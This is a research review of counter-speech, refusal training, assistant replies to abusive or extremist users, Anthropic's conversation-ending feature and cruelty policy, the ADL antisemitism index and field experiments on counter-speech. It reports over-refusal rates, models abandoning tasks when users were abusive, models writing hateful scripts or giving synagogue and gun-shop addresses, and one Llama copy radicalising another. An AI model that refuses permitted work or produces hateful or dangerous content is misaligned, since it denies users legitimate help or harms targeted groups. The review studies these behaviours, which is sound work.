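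Cima and colleagues traced much of the damage to a change in style. They checked whether each reply told the user what to do, appealed to a norm or opened with a command. Every reply from the original model did at least one of these, but 82.8% of replies from the copy trained only on Multi-target CONAN did none. The researchers count those as failures because the replies argued against the claim without addressing the person who made it. This is a strange standard for counter-speech, since most replies that stick to the facts would fail it, including "Apart from all the scientists that are also Muslim?" Perhaps raters picturing a public forum want replies that sound like a moderator's, whereas a user in a private chat might prefer the argument.

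*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the closest match on the refusal side, splits refusals of harmful requests into two parts, the statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned copies of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. The explanations came in two versions. One named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the other said only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

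The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon, and how often they obeyed malicious requests.

| Replies in training | Llama 3.1, harmless | Llama 3.1, malicious | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Statement and explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
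| Explanation that names the act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |
| Generic explanation | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |

Dropping the statement greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models obeyed a few more malicious requests. Models trained only on explanations resisted jailbreaks about as well as those trained on both parts, and better than those trained only on the statement. Adding an explanation after the statement made the models slightly worse on harmless questions.

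These results support the argument that a model learns more when its replies depend on the content of each message. Explaining why a particular act is harmful is also closer to counter-speech than a stock refusal is. But Kim and Kim used harmful requests, not hateful claims, and their explanations began as parts of refusals that another model had rewritten. They didn't test whether a model trained this way would rebut a false claim about Muslims or answer an insult calmly.

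In another experiment, they put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation and trained Llama 3.1 again. The phrase isn't a refusal, yet the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% for ordinary refusals with explanations. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised that 39% to 55%. Some of the over-refusal therefore comes from repeating any fixed opening beside harmful messages, whether or not it is a refusal. Many of the human warnings in *CROWDCOUNTER* are reworked templates, so training on them may cause some of the same over-refusal that counter-speech was supposed to avoid.

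## How current assistants answer abusive and extremist users

Companies train today's assistants with some mixture of refusals, human replies and written principles. They rarely publish the mixture, but anyone can insult an assistant and record how it answers. Researchers were doing this to chatbots well before ChatGPT existed.

### What people thought of replies to abuse in 2018

Cercas Curry and Rieser found a preference for polite refusal in a crowd study that began with 600,000 conversations between American customers and a conversational system. About 5% of this material included abuse, most of it sexually explicit, and the researchers condensed the abuse into 109 typical remarks. In the summer of 2018 they sent these to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and eight other ordinary systems, and to five adult chatbots that served as examples of what not to do. Crowdworkers then rated, from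 0 to 1, how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace.

| Type of reply | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
| No answer | (silence) | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime", to a user who says "Talk dirty to me" | 0.429 |
| Not knowing | "I don't understand." | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
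| Changing the subject | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.414 |
| Playing along | "That's right, I am a woman bot." | 0.408 |
| Flirting | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | (a slur) | 0.341 |

Most differences in the middle of the table are too small to be meaningful. The averages also don't show how much a reply's suitability depended on the rater's age and what the user had said. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes a score of 0.308, while every younger group gave them at least 0.427. Telling the user off ranked third after sexual insults but only eighth after questions about the bot's gender or sexuality. To please these raters, a developer would have needed several replies and a way to choose between them.

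Commercial assistants of the time mostly played along, joked or said they didn't know. Alexa refused politely in only 2% of its replies and Cortana in 17%.

Two systems that had learned from data did worse, in opposite ways. The researchers trained one on Reddit conversations from which they had removed everything containing abusive words. People could read 44% of its replies as flirtatious, and when a user said "I love watching porn", it answered "Please tell me more about that!" It was rated no better than two of the adult chatbots. Two years later, BlenderBot's developers warned of the same problem with cleaned training data. The other, which retrieved existing replies instead of composing its own, insulted the user back 38% of the time.

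Cercas Curry and Rieser themselves said that the real test should come from people using a system. The Alexa researchers ran such a test in 2020, and bare refusals did badly.

### Five messages of rising abuse

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. The study tested eight models in July 2026, using conversations of five user messages each. The first message was a harmless request, such as debugging code. The next four escalated from frustration to an insult, then to personal abuse and finally to sustained abuse, while the task stayed the same. A model that stopped helping would therefore be reacting to the user's behaviour rather than to a dangerous request.

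The researchers wrote eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing. They ran every script three times in English and three times in Chinese, which makes 48 conversations per model. For comparison, they ran eight more five-message conversations per model in which the user stayed frustrated but never made a personal insult. Three other models, which weren't told who had written a reply, judged all 2,240 replies, and the majority decided. They looked for five things:

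- Hard disengagement is an unconditional statement that the assistant won't continue, with no way back offered.
- Soft withdrawal is any other step back, such as pausing until the user is ready.
- Continued availability means an explicit offer or invitation to go on.
- Task-related work means substantive content in that reply, such as code, an explanation or a plan.
- Boundary setting means responding explicitly to the user's tone or treatment of the assistant.

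A reply can have several of these features. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" sets a boundary and signals continued availability. However, a reply with hard disengagement cannot also have soft withdrawal or continued availability.

The table counts the replies to the fifth message, out of 48 for each model.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task work | Boundary |
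|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Gemini left the conversation half the time, usually with a short message such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." It never mentioned the user's tone. "Understood" sounds like a reply to someone who has told the assistant to go away, so Gemini may have been obeying the user more than objecting to them.

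Claude Fable 5 did almost the opposite. It objected to the abuse in 47 of 48 replies and offered more help in all 48, but it did any task work in only 7. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 objected and kept working in most replies. Grok did task work in 44 replies and set a boundary in 36, so it must have done both in at least 32. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 26.

### Why one refusal score isn't enough

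A single refusal rate for this table would depend on which replies count as refusals. If only hard disengagement counts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 tie at zero, even though GPT-5.5 worked on the task more than five times as often. If soft withdrawal also counts, Fable 5 refuses more than any other model, with 42 replies to Gemini's 36, even though Gemini left 24 times and Fable 5 never did. If every reply without task work counts, the two are almost level, at 41 and 42.

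Which count matters depends on the user. Someone who swears because a spreadsheet formula has failed for the third time still has a broken formula after the assistant says "I can help when you are ready," so Fable 5's warm invitation is only a little better for them than Gemini's goodbye. But someone who is being cruel for fun loses nothing of value if the assistant stops working, and the invitation lets them return if they decide to behave better.

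The same problem affects training data. A dataset that sorts replies into refusals and answers would put "I will leave the conversation here" and "I'll wait until you're ready" in the same category, and a model trained on those replies could learn either to end the conversation or to wait.

### How far to trust the results

The differences between models are much too large to be luck. Guey and colleagues took the eight models' replies to each combination of script, language and repetition, shuffled the models' names among them, and recalculated how much hard disengagement varied from model to model. They did this 100,000 times and never got as much variation as in the real data. They also compared Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 48 matched conversations. In 15 of these only GPT-5.6 Sol left, and in none did only Fable 5 leave. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that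 left, the probability of so lopsided a result would be:

2 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006

The researchers chose their analyses after seeing the replies, but this is a minor weakness because the gaps are wide. Gemini still had the highest rate whichever script they left out.

The exact rates are less certain. A model that left in none of 48 conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 7%, and Gemini's could be from about 36% to 64%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 48 conversations were independent, when they come from only eight scripts.

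Out of 384 conversations, models left none in reply to the first three messages, 4 in reply to the fourth and 62 in reply to the fifth. The totals for English and Chinese were nearly the same, at 30 and 32 of 192 conversations each, though individual models left more often in one language than the other. Models rarely left users who were only frustrated. On the two scripts that the researchers used for both kinds of user, models left 1 of 64 frustrated users and 11 of 96 abusive ones. The two sets of messages differed in several ways, so abuse may not fully explain the difference.

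Models in this test could write that they were leaving but couldn't end the conversation, so the script continued. In four conversations, a model wrote at the fourth message that it wouldn't continue. In three of those, it answered the next message with something other than a hard disengagement.

Human coders checked a large share of the replies. The models' labels matched theirs fairly well for hard disengagement, with an F1 score of 0.84, but less well for soft withdrawal, at 0.64 to 0.68. Some of this fuzziness is visible in the table, where Grok 4.5 has 14 soft withdrawals and 44 replies with task work, so at least ten of its replies must have included both.

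The judges also saw only the last message and the reply. If that message was an insult without a request, an assistant could earn credit for task work only by returning to the task unprompted. This may be a little unfair to the Claude models, although Grok and GPT-5.5 found useful work to do in response to the same messages. Nobody checked whether the assistants' task work was correct.

*Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), an article on the online news site EconoTimes, describes two experiments on how rudeness affects model performance, with conflicting results. In 2024, Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often made models perform worse. In 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions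 per run on their 50-question test.

The biggest gap for this report is that Guey and colleagues didn't code apology, empathy, humour or de-escalation, which are among the things human dialogues are supposed to teach. The scripted user couldn't be calmed down anyway, because the fourth message contained the same personal abuse however the assistant had answered the third. The researchers also used the models through their programming interfaces without adding instructions, while an airline's assistant, for example, probably has instructions about staying polite. The results describe the versions available in July 2026.

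### Claude's option to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats on its own products. The intended cases included users who kept asking for sexual content involving minors, not just insults, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations*.

Claude is supposed to end a chat only after trying several times to refuse and redirect the user, or if the user asks it to. A reporter who tried to provoke it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* couldn't get it to end the chat. That was one person's attempt, but it is consistent with the feature being a last resort and with the later repeated-abuse test, in which neither Claude model left in 48 conversations. The two aren't quite comparable, because the later test looked only at what the models wrote.

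Goa (2026) explains in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Claude isn't meant to end a chat when someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. This exception might apply to an extremist user who talks about burning down a mosque. OpenAI's policy on illegal activity, by contrast, requires its model to disengage when a user says they intend to do harm. The policies may differ less in practice than they seem to, since Claude can refuse to help with a plan and still keep the person talking.

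Ending a chat is a mild penalty because the user can open a new one straight away, so it may not stop the abuse. Goa pointed out in October 2026 that Anthropic had never published figures on how often Claude uses the feature. Figures on what users do next would be even more useful. Ending the chat works rather well if most of them open a new one and ask a normal question, but it achieves little if they carry on with the abuse.

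### The rule against sustained abuse

Anthropic later banned cruelty to Claude. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, mentions abusive behaviour toward its models among changes that mostly concern influence operations, weapons, surveillance and other more familiar dangers. The rule took effect on 12 November. It covers users who are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", as Anthropic told CBS News for *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic exempts frustration, testing and dark themes in creative work, so a novelist can still have Claude play the victim of a bully.

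Sood noticed that the wording about abuse doesn't mention banning anyone, but the general enforcement clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access. Still, ending the chat remains the main response on Claude.ai and Claude Code, according to EconoTimes. The policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product, where ending the chat may not be available.

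Anthropic's reason is that it doesn't know whether Claude has interests that deserve moral consideration. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher, estimated in 2025 that there was a 15% chance that Claude was conscious, and that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate for itself was 15–20%. The second number is weak evidence, because training affects a model's statements about itself.

Some critics reject the premise that AI could be conscious, as Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have done publicly. Others worry that Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude will lead people to humanise AI. Harkness (2026) raises this concern in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports similar warnings that the rule will encourage people to treat machines as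 though they had human feelings.

The worry about humanising AI has some merit. Many users already confide in chatbots, and a rule against hurting one strongly suggests that it can be hurt. But this is a better objection to the rule than to letting Claude end a conversation. Someone who thinks Claude isn't conscious at all can still accept that, after twenty insults and no request, the assistant has nothing left to do.

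The other complaint is that the wording is vague. IBTimes UK asks how Anthropic will judge borderline cases, and "no discernible purpose" does leave a lot open to interpretation. If a teenager spends an hour threatening Claude to see what it will do, that could count as cruelty for no good reason or as testing a model, and the transcript would look the same either way.

Some people suspect that Anthropic introduced its ban to get cleaner training data, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude*. This is possible, since consumer conversations can be used for training under certain conditions, such as the user's permission. But a ban would be an odd way to get cleaner data, because Anthropic can leave abusive conversations out of its training data without forbidding them. Under the second of the three views, it might also want to keep the ones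 in which Claude answered well.

### The ADL's index of antisemitism and extremism

None of this concerns hatred of other people, where leaving the conversation means a false claim goes unanswered. The largest public test of how assistants handle such claims is the AI Index, released in January 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) summarises the results.

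Between August and October 2025, the ADL held more than 25,000 chats with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama, covering 37 topics in three categories. "Anti-Jewish" covers Holocaust denial and classic prejudices, such as the claim that Jews control the media. "Anti-Zionist" covers what the ADL regards as antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism. "Extremist" covers narratives and conspiracy theories from violent or radical movements across the political spectrum. In each category, the ADL used survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, requests to summarise a document, and images.

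Human and AI evaluators judged how well each model detected and countered harmful ideas. Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* reports that Claude came first with 80 out of 100, ChatGPT second with 57 and Grok last with 21. Particle News' *ADL index ranks Claude best at countering antisemitism* gives scores of 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini and 31 for Llama.

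The ADL's index asks models to counter claims, so it presumably gives a rebuttal more credit than a bare refusal. If so, it differs from the hate classifier in Piot and Parapar's experiment, which favoured refusal. A model trained only to refuse would do very well on the classifier but only moderately well on the index. Claude's score of 80 therefore reflects how well it argues back by the ADL's standard, and doesn't show that it is the least likely model to say something hateful.

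The models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries laid out the arguments for a hateful theory, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without rebutting it or noting that it was harmful. Some models also wrote hateful text on request. One wrote a YouTube script in which a character blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse.

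Of the ADL's five formats, survey questions are the closest to the exchanges in existing counter-speech datasets, and the models already handle them best. The models fail when the hateful content is part of a task, such as summarising a document or writing a script, and the datasets contain few examples of this kind. A model that learned everything in CONAN might therefore improve on survey questions, which it already handled well, but not on summaries.

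It is also unclear how much an assistant should rebut a text it is asked to summarize. A history teacher who asks for a summary of a Nazi pamphlet wants to know what the pamphlet says. One sentence noting that its claims are false would do no harm, but a summary that is half rebuttal is a bad one. People who think assistants lecture too much could reasonably dispute some of the points models lost here.

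### The anti-Zionist category

The middle category is the hardest to interpret. Zionism is the movement for a Jewish state, and today it mostly means supporting Israel as one. People, including Jews, disagree bitterly about when opposing it becomes antisemitic. The claim that Zionists secretly run the banks is the old conspiracy theory about Jews with "Zionists" substituted for "Jews". But it is a political position to say that Israel should become a single state with equal votes for Jews and Palestinians, which some people consider antisemitic in effect and others consider simply democratic.

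An evaluator has to draw a line between these, and the score depends on where. If a model presents the second position fairly, with the arguments on each side, it might lose points from an evaluator who wanted a rebuttal but gain them from one who wanted balance. It is also easy to blur the distinction. The ADL describes its subject as bias against "Jews and Zionists/Zionism", but Jewish Insider describes it in the first sentence of its article as bias against "Jews and Israel".

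An overall score that mixes this category with Holocaust denial therefore partly measures agreement with the ADL. The separate results are more useful. Models were better at refuting classic anti-Jewish claims than anti-Zionist ones, which could mean that they miss antisemitism expressed in political language or decline to treat contested opinions as bigotry. Both are probably true of some replies, and someone would have to read them to find out which is more common. The finding that models do well against old prejudices and struggle most with extremist material doesn't depend on this dispute.

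An earlier ADL report is another reason for caution about the ranking. In March 2025 the ADL found GPT and Claude particularly biased against Israel and Llama the worst model overall, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *ADL Report* (2025). By the autumn the ADL ranked Claude best of six models and judged it exceptional at countering anti-Zionist theories. Anthropic may have improved Claude in between, or the second set of questions may have suited it better.

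### Extremist users who keep going

The ADL designed its test to reflect "average users—not bad actors". That was sensible, since far more people will ask an assistant to summarise a hateful document than will try to convert the assistant to their views. But the index therefore covers hateful content better than it covers hostile users. A committed extremist responds to the first rebuttal with a statistic, then a grievance, then an accusation of censorship, so the assistant's later replies may matter more than its first.

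Extremist users may also want practical help. According to Jewish Insider, the ADL published another study in December 2025 in which several leading models gave dangerous answers when asked for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. Counter-speech is no substitute for refusing such requests, and an assistant that supplies the addresses has failed however well it argues against antisemitism.

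*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirty-turn conversations about extreme beliefs, but the roles differ from those of an assistant answering an extremist user. One copy of Llama 3.1, a small model, played a person with a profile taken from a real American survey respondent, and another copy tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the first copy how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war.

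In a control version, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally. Compared with the control, the pressure made the character more extreme on every measure. The effect was larger for beliefs the character already cared about than for those it had considered unimportant. Changing one belief also shifted related beliefs but hardly affected unrelated ones, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model was just giving higher and higher numbers.

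The model was playing an impressionable person, and playing that part well means being easily persuaded, so this experiment shouldn't be read as a 30-turn test of assistants. Many of the beliefs were also harmless, such as the idea that retirement improves people's lives, so the model's willingness to go to war is better evidence about Llama 3.1's role-playing than about radicalisation. However, the length of the conversation did affect one result. When the second copy pushed an unimportant belief, support for violent protest at first fell, as it did in the control, and rose slightly above the control only after about ten turns. Researchers who had stopped at the fifth turn would have concluded that the pressure had no effect on that measure.

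The goading experiment with early chatbots suggests the same, since unacceptable replies became more likely with every turn. A convincing test of assistants would need a persistent user who reacts to what the assistant says for at least ten or twenty turns, and people to check the later replies for accuracy and tone as well as hate. It would also need to count how often the assistant agrees with the user. Over a long argument, an assistant could concede small points to keep the peace and move from "that's false" to "you raise a fair concern" without writing a sentence that a hate classifier would flag.

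### Tracing the behaviour back to training

The methods companies have described may explain these results. Anthropic's constitution permits Claude to set boundaries, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 47 of 48 replies. Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, has a similar profile, with constant availability, no hard disengagement and little work. Perhaps the written principles produced both profiles.

The difference between OpenAI's two models shows that such a match proves little. GPT-5.5 never left a conversation and did task work in 38 out of 48, while GPT-5.6 Sol left 15 times and did task work in 12. OpenAI had been using safe-completion training since GPT-5, so if both models had it, it can't explain why they differ so much. The cause could be the example replies, the reward, the model's size or hidden instructions that the company adds to every request. Guey and colleagues list several of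 these possibilities but don't try to choose between them.

The ADL's ranking is also consistent with all three views on training. Claude could have scored 80 because of its constitution, because its fine-tuning data included people arguing with antisemites, because its pretraining data kept more rebuttals, or because it was the most capable of the six models at spotting a conspiracy theory inside a document.

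Researchers could trace these behaviours to a stage of training in open models, because their developers publish the training data and save a copy of the model after each stage. Yang and colleagues used such copies to find when models start tending to agree with users. Guey and colleagues have made their abusive scripts public, so other researchers could run them on the same copies to see when models start to walk away, wait politely or carry on with the work. Each behaviour might first appear in pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training. The researchers could then search that stage's data for the replies the model seems to be imitating and retrain the model without them.

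## Do counter-speech replies change the people who receive them?

A developer who could trace every reply to its training data would still have to decide which replies to encourage. An obvious test is whether a reply makes the hostile person less hostile. If counter-speech does that and refusals don't, developers have a strong reason to train on it. If counter-speech doesn't make recipients less hostile, it still avoids condoning the hatred and may make for a better exchange than a refusal. It may also help bystanders, but a private chat usually has none, so the case for training on it would rest mostly on the other two benefits.

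### Appeals to empathy on Twitter

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports the field experiment that later ones build on. The researchers randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had just posted something racist or xenophobic to receive either a public reply or none. The replies came from accounts that gave no hint of the owner's gender or ethnicity. Some appealed to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." Others warned that friends and family could see the tweet, or showed a funny animal picture with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting.

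Over the next four weeks, users in the empathy group posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average than users who got no reply. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the reduction in xenophobic tweets as a drop of about a third, but the effect is small, at 0.1 standard deviations. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

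The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The drop in xenophobic tweets was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and was clearly not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.112). The same users also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't fall significantly. Some of them may have tweeted less without becoming less xenophobic.

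Several of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up with 2,102 users, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They tested three kinds of reply that asked people to see a post as its targets would, and a fourth that simply disapproved. One of the perspective replies began, "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." Among users who got no reply, 5.1% deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after an appeal to perspective. The difference between the perspective and no-reply groups was still significant after correction (p = 0.012), but the xenophobic share of users' later tweets again didn't fall significantly.

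Bystanders gave the original tweets 0.9 likes on average after an appeal to perspective, compared with 2.0 when nobody replied. Part of that difference arises because deleted tweets were counted as having no likes. The users who received counter-speech rarely sounded persuaded. Of their 418 answers to it, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hatred or attacked the account that sent it, and the rest were neutral.

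### Replies written by a language model

People wrote the replies in both of those experiments. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) compared replies that Llama 3 wrote for each hateful post with fixed messages that would fit any post. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2024 on 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) and followed them for two weeks.

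| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Llama 3, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The fixed warning did best, with about one fewer hateful post per user than no reply (p = 0.022). This nearly reverses the 2021 result, in which appeals to empathy worked and warnings didn't. In the newer study, users who got Llama 3's appeals to empathy were significantly less likely to delete their posts than users who got no reply. Llama 3's warnings were followed by more hateful posts than the fixed warnings were, and its appeals to empathy were followed by more toxicity than the fixed appeals were.

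The main analysis made 18 comparisons, so about one would reach significance by chance even if none of the replies had any effect. Four reached significance, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that tailoring helps, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

Bär and colleagues suggest that people may recognise tailored text as machine-written and feel deceived, and that X had become more hostile since the earlier experiments. They tested neither idea. If deception is the problem, an assistant has an advantage because its users already know they are talking to a machine. But they may still find a machine's appeals to empathy irritating.

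Simply stating an opinion without insults may work better than empathy or warnings. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that the least hate followed such replies, even when they cited no facts. The researchers matched similar cases but did not assign replies at random, so people may have stated opinions calmly in discussions that were already going well.

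### Bots that step into arguments on Reddit

Insults between individuals are a closer parallel to abuse of an assistant than racist posts are. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2019 and 2020 on 26,298 Reddit users who had insulted someone. The researchers assigned 2,955 of them to get one public reply from a bot, picked at random from 35 prepared messages that covered seven de-escalation strategies.

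Overall, the replies didn't work. Users who got one were about as likely as the others to insult someone in the following week, and the insulting share of their comments didn't fall. Among users who did insult someone again, the effect on the number of insults depended on their past behaviour. If *x* is the percentage of a user's comments in the previous month that were insults, the model estimates this ratio between the number of insults with a bot reply and without one:

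ratio = 1.064 × 0.987ˣ

At *x* = 1, the reply is associated with 5% more insults, and at *x* = 10 with 7% fewer. The two effects balance at just under 5%.

The table shows the same calculation for each strategy. The last column shows whether the share of insulting comments rose or fell in a separate model for users with *x* = 10.

| Strategy | Sample reply | Insults, *x* = 1 | Insults, *x* = 10 | Share, *x* = 10 |
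|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | +25% | −22% | Fell |
| Confront | "Just stop with the insults already." | +6% | −22% | Rose |
| Compromise | "can't we agree to disagree?" | −12% | −8% | Rose |
| Avoid | "Yikes, this is too much." | −3% | −6% | Fell |
| Apologise | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark" | −1% | 0% | Rose |
| Meme | A picture urging calm or respect | +1% | +21% | Fell |
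| Smooth | "Hey man, do you need a hug?" | +33% | +33% | Fell |

Hemphill and colleagues recommend appreciation on weak grounds. It was the only strategy that significantly reduced both measures among frequent insulters, but it was also associated with more insults from people who seldom insulted anyone, and it seemed to raise the odds that a user would insult someone again. In the unadjusted figures, all seven groups that got replies averaged slightly more insults in the following week (1.17 to 1.28) than users who got no reply (1.14). The researchers say they didn't aim to test individual strategies formally.

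They advise against apologising, and suggest that an apology may work only if it comes from the person at fault. Zeng and colleagues also found that hostility towards assistants was more common after an apology. But an assistant usually apologises for its own mistake, whereas the bot apologised for someone else's quarrel.

### Private talks with people who had posted toxic comments

All of these replies were public, and each person got only one. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, came closer to an assistant's situation by having chatbots talk privately with people who had behaved badly. With the moderators' permission, they invited users of seven large Reddit communities who had recently had a comment removed that Perspective also scored as toxic. About 12% accepted, giving 893 unpaid participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or to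 a control group that never heard from one.

They tried five styles in two waves. The three bots in the first wave opened by asking why the person had written the removed comment. One only explained what was wrong with the comment, one told stories and one appealed to the community's rules. Many people became defensive or found the bots condescending. The two bots in the second wave were more casual and focused less on the comment. One opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked about something the person had done online that they weren't proud of.

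The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in the second, and the share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. One person first defended a comment by saying the other user had been disgusting, then admitted to having "said something I shouldn't have". Another said they were lonely and went online for help, and that rejection there brought out their anger.

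The new questions may not fully explain the better result. The researchers had also changed the invitation, which 20% of people accepted in the first wave and only 9% in the second, so the second wave may have attracted people who were readier to reflect. The second wave also talked to GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. Still, the result fits the Alexa experiment, in which "Why did you say that?" did worst. The success of "ask first", the advice that ProsocialDialog's crowdworkers followed, may depend a good deal on whether the question sounds like an accusation.

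None of this carried over to people's later behavior. Over the following four weeks, the chatbot groups didn't differ significantly from the control groups in the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, or whether moderators removed another of their comments. They were also about as active as before, and in the second wave Reddit suspended them about as often as the control groups. Combining all the bots into one group didn't change the result.

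Foote and colleagues consider several explanations:

- People may have told the bot what they thought it, or the researchers, wanted to hear.
- They may have meant it and then failed to act on it. Many already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so awareness wasn't what they lacked.
- They may have improved in ways that a toxicity score misses, such as being kinder to others.
- Some may have improved while others got worse. The researchers found no sign of this, since neither reflection nor hostility in a conversation predicted a change in behaviour.
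- The people who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments anyway, which left little to improve.

The last explanation has the most support. The bots did best with people who had less toxic histories, while people with more toxic histories were much more likely to have a hostile conversation. In the researchers' model, moving from one standard deviation below average toxicity to one above raised the predicted probability of a hostile conversation by 0.80.

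The experiment also offers a little evidence about users who abuse the assistant itself. Some participants swore at the bots, dismissed them or tried to jailbreak them. The bots never answered angrily, and many of these people got bored and left. This supports staying calm, but a bot that politely refused every time might have bored them just as quickly.

### Conversations that change stated beliefs

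Chatbots look much more persuasive when researchers ask people what they believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that offered counter-evidence. The researchers reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was still there two months later. It also appeared in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The conversations also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories and changed what people said they intended to do.

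Costello and Rand then worked with Rabb, Levontin and others on *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which dealt with beliefs much closer to group hatred. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed that belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Others chatted with the model about working from home, and a third group read, without any arguments, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

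On a scale from 0 to 100, debunking reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat did and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement that the belief is dangerous. The second comparison may be the most useful result here for the training question, because such a statement is a lot like a refusal that gives a reason. The model followed instructions and had no special training on counter-speech, so the result supports rebuttals with evidence but doesn't show that human examples of them make better training data.

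Attitudes to Jews changed less than beliefs about them. Debunking had no significant effect on how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 who were initially unfavourable, ratings rose 7.3 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat. About a month later, roughly half of the effect on belief remained. In a simple comparison of the groups at that point, beliefs still differed, but attitudes among the initially unfavourable participants did not differ significantly. Debunking also worked somewhat less well on the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants, who most resemble hostile users.

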